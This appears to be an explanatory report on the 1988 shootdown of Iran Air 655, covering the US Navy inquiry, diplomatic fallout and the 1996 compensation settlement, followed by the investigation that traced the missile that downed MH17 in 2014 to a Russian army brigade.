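The Vincennes and the Sides called the aircraft nine times, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. Even if he was listening, he might not have realised the calls were for him, because they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed. Fogarty recommended that such calls also give the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a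 landmark.

Obeying such a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot near Dubai had followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. The American embassy apologised.

### Was Aegis at fault?

Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the Aegis combat system would be blamed, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, until leaks from the inquiry pointed to the crew. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed. The crew was wrong about the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code, all of which Aegis had recorded correctly. If Rogers had relied on the system's data alone, Fogarty wrote, he "might not have engaged" the aircraft.

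The sensors worked, but the system's design contributed to the mistake. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small console and say it aloud in a noisy room. The code reader stayed pointed at the airfield while the target moved away. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so a crew member typed the label "F-14" onto the large display. Officers then had no easy way to tell his guess from the accurate radar data beside it.

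Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and recommended putting the vital data on the main display. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

### The first American account

The United States admitted on the day of the shootdown that its ship had destroyed the airliner, whereas the Soviet Union had taken five days to admit shooting down KAL 007. President Reagan expressed regret but called the firing a proper defensive action. His government soon offered to pay the victims' families.

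Most of the first details were wrong. At his briefing that afternoon, Crowe said the airliner had been outside its air corridor and flying at about 450 knots (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He also said it was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which the Los Angeles Times published when Fogarty's findings came out. The airliner was in fact climbing above 12,000 feet at about 385 knots, three to four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor.

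Crowe's figures closely match the ship's mistaken reports, so he was probably repeating what the Navy had told him. The government corrected its account fairly quickly. Within weeks a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged that the Sides and the Dubai control tower had seen no descent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. On 19 August Carlucci and Crowe released Fogarty's findings, which contradicted Crowe's briefing on the main points, so the government was not in denial about the errors in its first account.

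The Vincennes's crew told the airliner by radio that they were in international waters, but in July 1992 Newsweek and ABC's Nightline reported that the ship had been inside Iran's territorial waters when it fired. Crowe conceded this on Nightline but denied a cover-up, and said that the helicopter had been over international waters when the gunboats first shot at it. According to *USS Viccenes*, a paper on the incident, the Pentagon had at first denied that the ship was in Iranian waters, but the ship's Aegis map of its positions confirmed it. Rogers maintained that he had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters in self-defense.

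This weakens the American case against Iran. Crowe had put the main responsibility on Iran because he believed the Iranians had started the fight, which is harder to maintain if the Vincennes had followed them into their own waters. Fogarty blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly close to hostilities that had gone on for hours. The airport's control tower did fail to warn the pilot, but the American ships had opened fire only four minutes before he took off. The public American account of the ship's location stayed wrong for four years, which comes close to denial.

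### No punishment, and medals

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct and recommended that the Navy discipline no one. Crist agreed about Rogers but sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked. The letter was private and would not have gone on the officer's record.

Crowe objected even to the letter. He thought the adviser's conduct was not culpable, and that with so much public attention the letter could hardly remain a private lesson. Carlucci had it withdrawn. The inquiry had established that several people made serious mistakes, but none of them received even a mild formal rebuke.

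Rogers remained in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his whole time as captain. The citation did not mention the airliner. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated air defence on 3 July, received a commendation medal for his conduct in that day's fighting. He was probably the officer whom Crist had tried to censure, though the published report leaves out the name. The crew received combat ribbons.

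American officials could say that these awards were for the fight with the gunboats or for long service. That distinction meant little in Iran, where the medals became a lasting grievance. The Navy could have avoided the offence with almost no downside by not giving Lustig a medal for that day.

### Iran goes to the United Nations

Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, took the case to the Security Council on 14 July. He rejected the American claims of error and self-defense and asked the Council to condemn the United States. Vice-President George Bush replied in person, defending the crew and blaming Iran for refusing to end its war with Iraq.

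On 20 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 616, which expressed distress and regret at the loss of life and welcomed an investigation by ICAO. The resolution did not condemn the United States, so the United States did not need to veto it, whereas the Soviet Union had needed its veto to block a resolution after KAL 007.

Iran had little more success at ICAO. In March 1989 the agency's Council deplored the shootdown but attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft. Five years earlier it had condemned the Soviet use of force against KAL 007, although the Soviets had also misidentified the aircraft. American influence and American behaviour probably each explain part of the difference. Washington had admitted firing, published its own inquiry and offered money, while Moscow had hidden the flight recorders. Iran took its complaint to the International Court of Justice in May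 1989.

In Iran, huge crowds attended the funerals and leaders promised revenge. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament and acting commander of the armed forces, argued against retaliating quickly while much of the world sympathised with Iran.

Iran did not openly retaliate with military force. It was in a poor position to do so, because it had lost much of its effective navy to American forces in April and was now losing ground to Iraq. In March 1989 a pipe bomb destroyed a van that Rogers's wife, Sharon, was driving in San Diego, but she escaped unhurt. Nobody has been charged, and no public evidence ties the bombing to Iran.

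### Did the shootdown help end the war with Iraq?

Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after the shootdown. The Security Council had demanded one a year earlier, in Resolution 598, but Iran had resisted it. The fighting stopped on 20 August 1988.

The best evidence for a link is the letter of acceptance that Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, sent to the UN Secretary-General on 17 July. He wrote that the war had begun to engulf other countries and innocent civilians, and gave the 290 deaths on the airliner as his example. Many Iranian leaders seem to have believed that the Americans had fired on purpose. If so, they may have taken the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side, even though the United States had not meant it as a threat.

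The argument against the view that the shootdown led Iran to accept a ceasefire is that Iran was already losing the war. Iraq had recaptured the Faw peninsula in April and won further battles in May and June. Fogarty recorded that, before the shootdown, American commanders expected Iran to strike back at shipping because of Iraq's recent successes. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, gave military reasons for accepting the ceasefire in a letter to senior officials, which Rafsanjani made public in 2006. His commanders had told him that they could not win for years, and then only with weapons that Iran had no means of getting.

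Khamenei's letter is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that has to accept terms it has long refused will want to present this as concern for civilians, and the airliner let Iran do so. The shootdown may have brought the decision forward by some weeks and made it easier to explain, but Iran's defeats would probably have forced it soon.

### Did Iran take revenge at Lockerbie?

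On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground. If Iran ordered the attack to avenge flight 655, its response to an accidental killing included the deliberate murder of 270 people, and this case belongs under escalation.

Some of the victims' relatives believe that Iran was responsible for the Lockerbie bombing. In *I thought the Lockerbie bombing was a closed case*, the BBC journalist Myles Bonnar (2026) reported that Jim Swire, whose daughter Flora died in the bombing, holds this view. Swire also thinks that Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, the Libyan intelligence officer whom a Scottish court convicted in 2001, was innocent. Iran had promised revenge for Iran Air 655. Two months before the bombing, German police arrested members of a Palestinian group with ties to Iran and Syria, and found a bomb hidden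 in a radio-cassette player, as the Lockerbie bomb was.

The case against Libya has weaknesses. The judges acquitted Megrahi's co-defendant. Dixon's *Review rejects key Lockerbie ‘evidence’* (2007) reported that a Scottish review commission had found that Megrahi might have suffered a miscarriage of justice, partly because new evidence undermined the main prosecution witness, a Maltese shopkeeper. A fragment of circuit board is also disputed. Investigators traced it to a Swiss company that had sold timers to Libya, but the company's owner later withdrew his testimony, according to Népszava's *Lockerbie után 37 évvel az Egyesült Államokban indul per*. Scottish judges nevertheless upheld the conviction in 2021, nine years after Megrahi's death.

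Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in 2003 and paid $2.7 billion to the families. This is weaker evidence than an ordinary confession, because Libya wanted to escape international sanctions. The Week's *Lockerbie bombing and the long wait for justice* also noted that Libya never directly admitted that Megrahi was guilty. But Libya had its own motive for the bombing after years of clashes with the United States, and doubts about the evidence against Megrahi are not evidence against Iran. No court has found that Iran took part. The public evidence better supports Libyan responsibility, though Iranian involvement remains possible.

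American prosecutors are pursuing another Libyan, Abu Agila Mas'ud, whom they accuse of building the bomb. He denies it. His lawyers dispute a confession he allegedly made to a Libyan police officer in 2012, according to Arab News' *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start*. In August 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled that jurors could hear the confession. Jury selection was due to start in Washington on 26 August. Five days earlier, new evidence came to light that neither side had known about, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed again after new evidence emerges*, and Friedrich postponed the trial.

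Neither the court nor the lawyers have said publicly what the new evidence is. At a hearing on 15 September, Friedrich said the trial might begin on 11 or 19 January 2027 and last about two months, according to The Straits Times' *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January*. A conviction would strengthen the case that Libyan agents built and planted the bomb, but it would not rule out that someone in Tehran had asked for the attack.

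## Why did the United States pay for Iran Air 655 without admitting fault?

President Reagan offered money to the victims' families on 11 July 1988, eight days after the shootdown and 17 days before the date on Fogarty's report. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House called the payment voluntary and ex gratia, repeated Reagan's defence of the cruiser's actions, and blamed Iran for prolonging the war. It also promised that the money would go to families, not governments. The Iranian families waited until February 1996, when the United States paid $61.8 million for the deaths.

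### The legal theory behind the offer

A senior official explained the reasoning to reporters that afternoon in the State Department's *Background Briefing on Iranian Airbus Compensation to Victims* (1988). He said that a state owes nothing for damage incidental to a lawful use of force, but must pay if the force was unlawful or grossly negligent. It may also pay as a matter of grace, whatever the law requires. He objected when reporters said "reparations", because the word implied wrongdoing.

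The official added that the United States normally paid nothing for damage incidental to military operations, and would pay nothing for its bombing of Libya. He thought the airliner was different because the crew had decided to shoot at that particular aircraft, which turned out to be civilian. The distinction is reasonable, but it undercuts his first rule. If the deaths were not incidental damage, the United States owed compensation only if the shot was unlawful or grossly negligent, and the Navy was still investigating. He told reporters that the inquiry would not affect the payments. Because the offer was ex gratia, the government could promise money before it knew how badly its crew had erred.

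The United States had diplomatic reasons to offer payment quickly. Officials hoped that doing so would improve the American image in Iran and the wider Muslim world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan OKs Payments to Iran Jet Victims' Kin* (1988). Some of the dead came from countries friendly to the United States, such as India and Italy. Vice-President Bush was also about to defend the crew at the Security Council, which would be easier if the United States had already offered to pay.

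The offer was unpopular at home. In a poll that month, 61% of Americans opposed compensation. The White House file that holds the State Department briefing also contains protests from local politicians. The commissioners of Sullivan County, Tennessee, who had heard a figure of $200,000 per victim, voted 16 to 4 to ask that the money go to American citizens instead. An Indiana legislator complained that Washington had taken only days to decide to pay foreigners, while the families of ten people killed when an Air Force jet hit an Indianapolis hotel were still waiting.

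Congress was also reluctant to pay. At an August hearing, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Cool to Payments for Iran Air Victims*, members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee demanded proof that the United States was largely to blame, and assurances that the money would reach the families and that Iran might help free American hostages in Lebanon. The pilot's sister-in-law, Nahid Sadeghi of Oklahoma, begged them not to tie the payments to other disputes with Iran. The denial of liability made the payments harder for the administration to defend, because members who heard that the Navy had done nothing wrong asked why they should pay.

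### Three lawyers disagree

In April 1989, the American Journal of International Law printed a debate about the payments. *Denial of Liability* (Leich 1989) presented the position of Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, that the United States owed nothing and could choose how much to pay.

Maier (1989), in *Ex Gratia Payments and the Iranian Airline Tragedy*, also saw no legal duty to pay. He thought ex gratia payments got help to victims when nobody could establish the facts, or when admitting liability would do a government too much political harm. He suggested $75,000 a passenger, the cap on Korean Air Lines' liability for KAL 007.

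Lowenfeld (1989), in *Looking Back and Looking Ahead*, disagreed with both. He accepted that the shootdown was an accident, and that the Vincennes had about seven minutes to decide, while the Soviets had two and a half hours in the case of KAL 007. But he argued that a state whose forces destroy an airliner is liable regardless of fault, once the cause is known. Because the passengers had not been careless, he argued, mistakes by their pilot or government could not cancel what the United States owed them. Like many lawyers, he thought that Article 3 bis already bound every state.

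Maier and Lowenfeld agreed that customary law develops partly through what governments say they are obliged to do. The denial therefore troubled Lowenfeld more than the form of the payment. If the United States paid while insisting that it owed nothing, it weakened a rule that protects everyone who flies.

Lowenfeld also accused the government of inconsistency. In each earlier shootdown he reviewed, the United States had treated the state that fired as legally responsible. This was the first case he knew of in which the United States itself had fired. In a letter to the journal, *Correspondence* (1989), he compared the case with the attack on the Stark. The State Department had demanded compensation from Iraq for that attack "in accordance with international law", and Iraq agreed to pay $27,350,374 for 37 sailors, or $739,199 each. This was about ten times the amount per passenger then under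 discussion for the airliner.

Lowenfeld was right that the American position was inconsistent. Even Maier noted that the American government had called payments by Israel and Iraq legally required, while both governments denied that they were. Lowenfeld's view of the law is less certain, because no court had decided whether the right of self-defence, which Article 3 bis preserves, covers a captain who wrongly believes he is under attack.

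Maier makes a better case that ex gratia payments are wise than Lowenfeld allowed. A government that must admit fault before it can pay may choose to do neither, as the Soviet Union did after KAL 007. But Maier's argument assumes that the payments reach the victims reasonably soon, and those for Iran Air 655 did not.

### Iran sues, and helps Washington find the money

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. According to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran complained that the United States had destroyed the airliner, refused to compensate Iran, and kept interfering with aviation in the Gulf. Iran also argued that the ICAO Council's decision on the matter that March was wrong.

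In its lawsuit, Iran relied on the Chicago Convention and the 1971 Montreal Convention, which deals with sabotage and other attacks on civil aviation. It later added the 1955 Treaty of Amity between Iran and the United States. American officials dismissed the lawsuit as a cynical ploy.

The lawsuit nevertheless solved a problem for the US government, because Reagan had promised money without knowing which account it would come from. The State Department's statute for paying foreign claims covered only the department's own activities. The Pentagon's claims statutes excluded combat. The Navy could settle claims of up to $1 million for damage by its ships, but only if American courts could hear that kind of claim.

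That left the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation from which the government pays court judgments and settlements without a new vote in Congress. In June 1989 the State Department asked whether it could use the fund, and William Barr, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, replied on 10 July. His opinion, the Justice Department's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989), worked through the statute as follows:

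- The Attorney General may settle a lawsuit out of the fund if a judgment in that suit would be payable from it. The suit must have begun or be imminent.
- Judgments of a "foreign court or tribunal" are payable. Barr thought the International Court of Justice qualified, though he admitted that the question was "not free from doubt".
- No other law may already provide for the payment, and he knew of none that did.
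- The Attorney General must find that paying serves American interests. Barr thought this easy, since the President had already said so.

Iran had already sued. Barr assumed that the other countries whose citizens had died would soon do the same, so the fund could cover them too.

The United States therefore described the payment publicly as a gift, but treated it under the Judgment Fund statute as the settlement of a lawsuit. The two descriptions are compatible, because defendants often settle claims they expect to win. Still, Barr's approach depended on treating the court as one whose judgments the United States might pay, while American lawyers were preparing to argue that the court had no jurisdiction.

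Lowenfeld had wanted Reagan to pay compensation from some Pentagon reserve and leave the question of blame for later. Barr's opinion suggests that this would have been harder than it sounds. But Barr's solution required settlement agreements with the governments concerned, so the Iranian families could not get money from the fund until Iran agreed to end its case.

### The offer of 1989

That same month the State Department set its offer to families at $250,000 for each victim who had worked full-time and $100,000 for each other victim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989). American diplomats sent the offer to Iran and five other countries. The department's spokesman repeated that international law did not require any payment.

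The United States would pay the Iranian families only if Iran allowed an acceptable intermediary to distribute the money, because it would not send the money through the Iranian government. The spokesman said that for the past year Iran had ignored American requests for information from the families. Iran's lawsuit asked for compensation to be paid to the Iranian government.

The case then moved slowly. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records the steps:

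| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1990 | Iran files its full argument, six weeks after the first deadline |
| March 1991 | The United States objects to the court's jurisdiction |
| September 1992 | Iran replies, after two extensions totalling nine months |
| December 1992 | ICAO submits comments |
| August 1994 | The two governments report negotiations and ask the court to postpone the hearing set for 12 September |
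| 22 February 1996 | Both governments drop the case |

Iran's written reply summarized the American objections and called them formalistic. The United States argued that Iran had broken the procedural rules for appealing from the ICAO Council, and that under the other two treaties Iran should have tried to negotiate or arbitrate before suing. It also disputed Iran's reading of those treaties. The court never ruled on these objections. The cancelled hearing would have dealt only with jurisdiction, so a judgment on the shootdown itself was probably years away.

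### What the settlement said

The two governments signed the settlement on 9 February 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recognised the shootdown as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret over the deaths. Iran gave up all its claims in the case and promised to protect the United States against any further claim by Iranian state bodies. Both governments agreed that the settlement set no legal precedent.

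In the published text of the settlement, the United States neither admits nor denies liability, and the words "ex gratia" do not appear. The two governments called the money for the heirs "compensation", a term each could explain to its own public as it liked. An annex sets out how the money was to be divided, but as the Kluwer Arbitration Blog noted, it seems never to have become public.

The settlement totaled $131.8 million because it also covered some old banking disputes before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The two countries had set up the Tribunal in The Hague under a 1981 agreement to deal with claims left over from the Iranian revolution and the seizure of the American embassy. One dispute concerned standby letters of credit, under which banks guarantee payment if a contractor fails to perform. When Iranian banks claimed money under these guarantees, American regulations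 had let companies record the amount in a blocked account instead of paying it. In 1990 the Tribunal ruled that this broke the 1981 agreement and told the two sides to negotiate over the consequences.

The United States was therefore paying partly for a breach that a tribunal had already found, and partly to end a case before any court could find one. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) shows where the money went:

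| Amount | Destination |
|---|---|
| $61.8 million | A Swiss bank, for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims |
| $15 million | The Security Account in the Netherlands, which pays Tribunal awards to American claimants |
| $55 million | An account of Iran's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York |

Some of the $15 million was money Iran had already been trying to recover, namely what remained in an escrow account at the Bank of England and in two former accounts at a Philadelphia bank.

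The governments did not trust each other to go first, so the agreement required seven steps to happen at a single meeting, including both payments, the Tribunal's award and the end of the court case. If any step failed, the settlement was void. The meeting took place on 22 February, and the agents of both governments confirmed that the transfers had gone through.

The two governments then described the deal differently. In *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, Briscoe reported for the Associated Press that the State Department said no American money would go to the Iranian government. The department said the $70 million for the bank claims would go into accounts that covered private American claims against Iran and Iran's expenses at the Tribunal. Tehran announced that the United States had paid Iran. Its news agency added that $30 million was for the lost aircraft, but American officials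 denied this.

The documents give some support to Iran's account. Under the two governments' joint request to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the full $131.8 million "shall be paid to the Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran". The Iranian arbitrators attached a remark to the award that the greater part of the sum was evidently for the airliner case. On the official figures, the heirs' money is only 47% of the total. If another $30 million was for the aircraft, the airliner case's share rises to 70%, which fits the remark. This is far from proof, since Iranian officials had strong reasons to say that Iran had been paid for its plane, and neither government published a breakdown of the $70 million.

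### How much for each victim?

The rates, according to Briscoe, were $300,000 for a victim who earned wages and $150,000 for one who did not. Let *w* be the number of wage earners and *n* the number of other victims:

*w* + *n* = 248

300,000*w* + 150,000*n* = 61,800,000

Dividing the second equation by 150,000 gives 2*w* + *n* = 412. Subtracting the first leaves *w* = 164, so *n* = 84. The wage earners' families received $49.2 million and the others $12.6 million. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported 250 Iranian dead, which would mean 162 wage earners and 88 others, but the settlement's own figure of 248 is the better one to use.

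The $61.8 million in compensation averaged $249,194 for each of the 248 Iranian victims, though no single death was compensated at that amount. Many accounts instead give $213,103.45 per passenger. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, for example, describes the money as compensation for the Iranian victims but divides it by all 290 dead. That total includes the crew, so the result is not a per-passenger figure. It also includes 42 people who were not on the Iranian list, and the United States had made separate offers for victims from other countries.

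The better comparison is with the offer of 1989. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between July 1989 and February 1996, so the old offer has to be adjusted:

| | Each wage earner | Each other victim | Total for 164 and 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of July 1989 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $49.4 million |
| The same offer in 1996 prices | About $311,000 | About $125,000 | About $61.5 million |
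| Settlement of February 1996 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $61.8 million |

This assumes that "full-time worker" in 1989 and "wage earner" in 1996 covered roughly the same people. If so, the families of those without wages did somewhat better by waiting, and the wage earners' families did slightly worse. Overall, the settlement was worth almost exactly what the United States had offered six and a half years earlier. The delay still left the families worse off, because they could have been spending the money or earning interest on it.

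### Why it took more than seven years

American politics caused most of the first year's delay. Congress was hostile, and the government had not yet chosen an amount or found a lawful source of money. By the end of July 1989 it had done both. The final sum was close to that amount, so disagreement over how much to pay for each life probably does not explain the rest of the delay.

The harder questions were who would receive the money and what accepting it would mean. Iran wanted a court to hold the United States responsible, and taking the 1989 offer would have meant accepting the American view that nobody owed anything. The United States wanted the families to have the money without appearing to pay their government. The bank claims let Iran announce a large payment to the state and let the United States say that the airliner money went only to the heirs.

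The United States ended the case without a ruling on whether an honest mistake excuses shooting down an airliner. In return, it stopped insisting that the payment be called a gift, at least in the published text, and expressed its regret in a signed agreement with a government it did not consider a friend. Iran got that expression of regret, the bank money, and perhaps something for its aircraft. It gave up its chance of a judgment against the United States and of a ruling on its challenge to the ICAO Council's decision.

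## How was the missile that hit MH17 traced to Russia?

Flight MH17 left Amsterdam for Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 and came down in eastern Ukraine that afternoon. Of its 283 passengers, 196 were Dutch, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Timeline*. The Ukrainian army was fighting separatists there who called their territory the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR).

The Soviet Union admitted within days that its forces had shot down KAL 007, as did the United States with Iran Air 655. Nobody has admitted responsibility for MH17, so investigators had to use evidence to establish what weapon destroyed the aircraft, where it was launched, who supplied it and who fired it. Both Russia and Ukraine had missiles of the type that hit the airliner, so identifying the type was not enough to show who was responsible.

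### Who investigated, and how long it took

On 21 July 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2166, which supported an independent international investigation and demanded that all states cooperate in holding those responsible to account. Russia voted for it, and the same day its defence ministry blamed Ukraine at a press conference.

The Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause of the crash. It had no power to say who was responsible and named nobody, according to a Reuters report in the Gulf Times. Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine, later joined by Malaysia, formed a Joint Investigation Team to gather evidence for a criminal trial.

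| Date | Time since the shootdown | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2014 | 3 weeks | The Joint Investigation Team forms |
| 29 July 2015 | 1 year | Russia vetoes a UN tribunal |
| 13 October 2015 | 15 months | The Safety Board identifies the weapon and a launch area of 320 square kilometres |
| 28 September 2016 | 26 months | The team identifies the launch field and says the launcher came from Russia |
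| 24 May 2018 | 46 months | The team traces the launcher to a Russian army brigade |
| 17 November 2022 | 8 years 4 months | A Dutch court accepts that a missile from a Russian launcher hit MH17 |
| 8 February 2023 | Over 8½ years | The team reports on who approved the supply, cannot identify the crew and suspends its inquiry |

### What destroyed the aircraft?

In the last 20 milliseconds of the cockpit recording, four microphones picked up a sound wave too short for a person to hear. It reached each microphone at a slightly different time, which allowed investigators to work out that it came from outside the aircraft, above the left side of the cockpit. It did not resemble the last sounds recorded on airliners destroyed by bombs on board, including the one at Lockerbie. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) explained this evidence to the trial court.

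The wreckage was also evidence of an explosion outside the aircraft. Investigators found soot on the outer skin but not on the inside, and holes that pointed inwards. Some metal had bulged outwards, which could suggest a bomb on board, but similar panels bulged the same way when investigators exploded a missile near them. According to the BBC's *MH17 report*, the front section fell 2.3 kilometres from the aircraft's last recorded position, while the rear flew on for 8.5 kilometres.

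There was never much evidence that a bomb destroyed MH17. In August 2015 the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda published a recording of two supposed CIA agents plotting to destroy the airliner, alongside comments from people who called the story wrong or impossible. Dutch border police had questioned more than 60 witnesses about the aircraft's time at Amsterdam's airport and found nothing irregular.

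The Russian defence ministry made a more serious claim, that a Ukrainian fighter had been close to MH17. The Joint Investigation Team (2016) checked this against Ukrainian and Russian radar data, recordings of air traffic controllers, and data from a mobile radar that was testing new software in Ukraine. The team found no aircraft near enough to have shot down the airliner. Shortly before the team presented these results, Russia announced that it had found more radar data and had also concluded from this data that no second aircraft was responsible.

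### Which weapon was it?

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation into the crash of flight MH17* identified the weapon as a 9M38-series missile with a 9N314M warhead, fired from a Buk. The Buk is a system of tracked vehicles that fire missiles at aircraft. The warhead contains metal pieces shaped like bow ties.

The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes three objects that the judges relied on. One was an incomplete bow-tie fragment from the body of a crew member. Another was a green lump stuck in the groove of a cockpit window, which matched part of a Buk missile's base plate. The third was a coiled piece of metal from a frame of the aircraft, which matched a panel on the missile. None could have been planted on the ground later, because the explosion had driven them into the aircraft and the people aboard.

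Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, rejected the Safety Board's conclusions and proposed a different Buk model and launch location, according to Flying's *Dutch Safety Board*. It argued that the fragment was too light to be a bow tie, because it weighed 5.7 grams and an intact bow tie weighs 8.1. But when investigators detonated a complete missile, some of its bow ties broke into pieces as light as 2.5 grams. The lump and the panel also point to a Buk, but they would fit an older or a newer missile, so the precise warhead model depends mainly on the bow tie.

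Investigators also had a missile's engine casing and exhaust nozzle, both found in eastern Ukraine. The Joint Investigation Team (2018) published the numbers marked on these parts and asked the public for help in tracing them. Four months later, Russia's defence ministry said its archives showed that the missile had gone to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. Even if that is true, it does not show who had the missile in 2014. The court did not need to settle this question, because it relied only on fragments recovered from bodies or trapped in the wreckage.

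### Where was the launch site?

The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* put the explosion at 13:20 UTC, or 16:20 local time. The Board placed the launch site within an area of 320 square kilometres, which was too large to show which side had fired. The Joint Investigation Team narrowed the site to a field of about 500 by 600 metres near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory.

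Photographs of the missile's smoke trail helped locate the field. One man photographed it from his balcony in the town of Torez, and two pictures from the nearby town of Snizhne appeared online. Each picture shows only the direction of the trail from the camera, but the lines of sight from the two towns cross slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. The Netherlands Forensic Institute found no tampering with the Torez photographer's camera or memory card, and the Dutch weather institute checked when he had taken the pictures.

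A separatist fighter known as M58 gave the most direct account. He told investigators that he was standing near the field when he heard an explosion, saw a missile zigzag upwards and watched an aircraft fall. He said he then found a Buk launcher with one missile missing. His interviews were inconsistent about times and distances, and The Hague District Court gave those details little weight. It believed his central account, partly because investigators had verified much of what he said about his service with the separatists. He was also incriminating his own side, which makes his testimony more persuasive.

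Satellite images from before and after the shootdown show a dark patch appearing in the corner of the field, with tracks more than three metres wide leading to it. The images were taken several days apart, so by themselves they prove only that something happened there in between. A journalist who filmed the field on 22 July described traces of fire. The United States also told investigators that the missile came from about six kilometres south of Snizhne, which matches the field's location. Dutch military intelligence and a Dutch prosecutor saw the secret evidence and thought it supported the US conclusion, but outsiders cannot check it.

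Russia's defence ministry and Almaz-Antey said the missile came from a Ukrainian Buk near another village, Zaroshchenske. Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce Almaz-Antey's calculations because the company had not explained its methods clearly. The court considered the company knowledgeable but not independent, and gave no weight to its findings where the reasoning was not transparent. The Joint Investigation Team also argued that separatists held Zaroshchenske at the time, but the English text of its presentation contradicts itself on this point, so the technical evidence is a better rebuttal of the Zaroshchenske claim.

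Lawyers for Oleg Pulatov, one of the four men on trial, suggested that Ukrainian forces near Zaroshchenske had fired at an Air India airliner and hit MH17 instead. The court pointed out that the Air India flight was far out of range. The launcher's radar would also have been pointing east, toward that flight, while MH17 was approaching from the northwest, so the missile could not have picked up a radar reflection from MH17.

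### Who supplied the launcher?

Within days of the crash, people were sharing pictures of a Buk launcher travelling through separatist territory. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) describes how investigators checked one of these pictures, which the French magazine Paris Match published on 24 July 2014. It showed the launcher on a truck that had a telephone number on its side.

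The number led investigators to a company in Donetsk. Its owner recognised the truck and said that armed separatists had taken over his business on 8 July. He had a receipt signed by a fighter called Batya. Ukraine arrested Batya in December 2015, and he then confirmed his part in the takeover. Investigators later obtained the video the picture came from. They compared its background with Google Street View, and a weather expert examined the shadows to work out when it was filmed.

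In September 2018 Russian officials claimed that this video and others were forgeries. They had drawn lines along the truck and the launcher, and argued that the lines did not meet where the rules of perspective required. The Dutch forensic experts replied that the method works only on lines known to be parallel, and that the launcher could have been resting at an angle on the trailer. A phone or dashboard camera can also distort moving objects because it records an image row by row. When several of the experts tried the Russian method, their results differed from one another. Russia never gave investigators its own experts' reports.

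Other images show the launcher on the same truck in Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez, and then driving south from Snizhne under its own power. The judges counted four missiles in the Makiivka video, but one was missing in a video from Luhansk early the next morning. The phones of the separatists escorting the launcher connected to masts along the same route. In calls intercepted on the morning of the shootdown, separatists discussed a Buk that was on its way to "Pervomaiske".

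The Joint Investigation Team traced the launcher by comparing scratches, markings and other distinctive features in the images with pictures of many other launchers. It found a match in a convoy that had left the Russian city of Kursk on 23 June 2014. The vehicles belonged to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public images and data, had traced the launcher to the same brigade in November 2014, three and a half years earlier. The official team said it needed the extra time to collect evidence that would stand up in court. It later found transport orders in the email accounts of several people, including officers of the brigade. According to the Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023), number plates listed in the orders matched those in pictures of the convoy, which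 is important corroboration because it does not depend on comparing scratches. The team also concluded that the launcher and its crew entered Ukraine near the convoy's destination in the early hours of 17 July and returned to Russia the next day.

It is less certain who approved the supply. In early June 2014 Igor Girkin, the DPR's military commander, asked the Russian-installed leader of Crimea, Sergei Aksyonov, for anti-aircraft weapons with trained crews. On 7 June an aide to Aksyonov said in an intercepted call that the decision on military support had been delayed by a week because the only person who could make it was at a summit in France. President Vladimir Putin had been in France for the D-Day commemorations.

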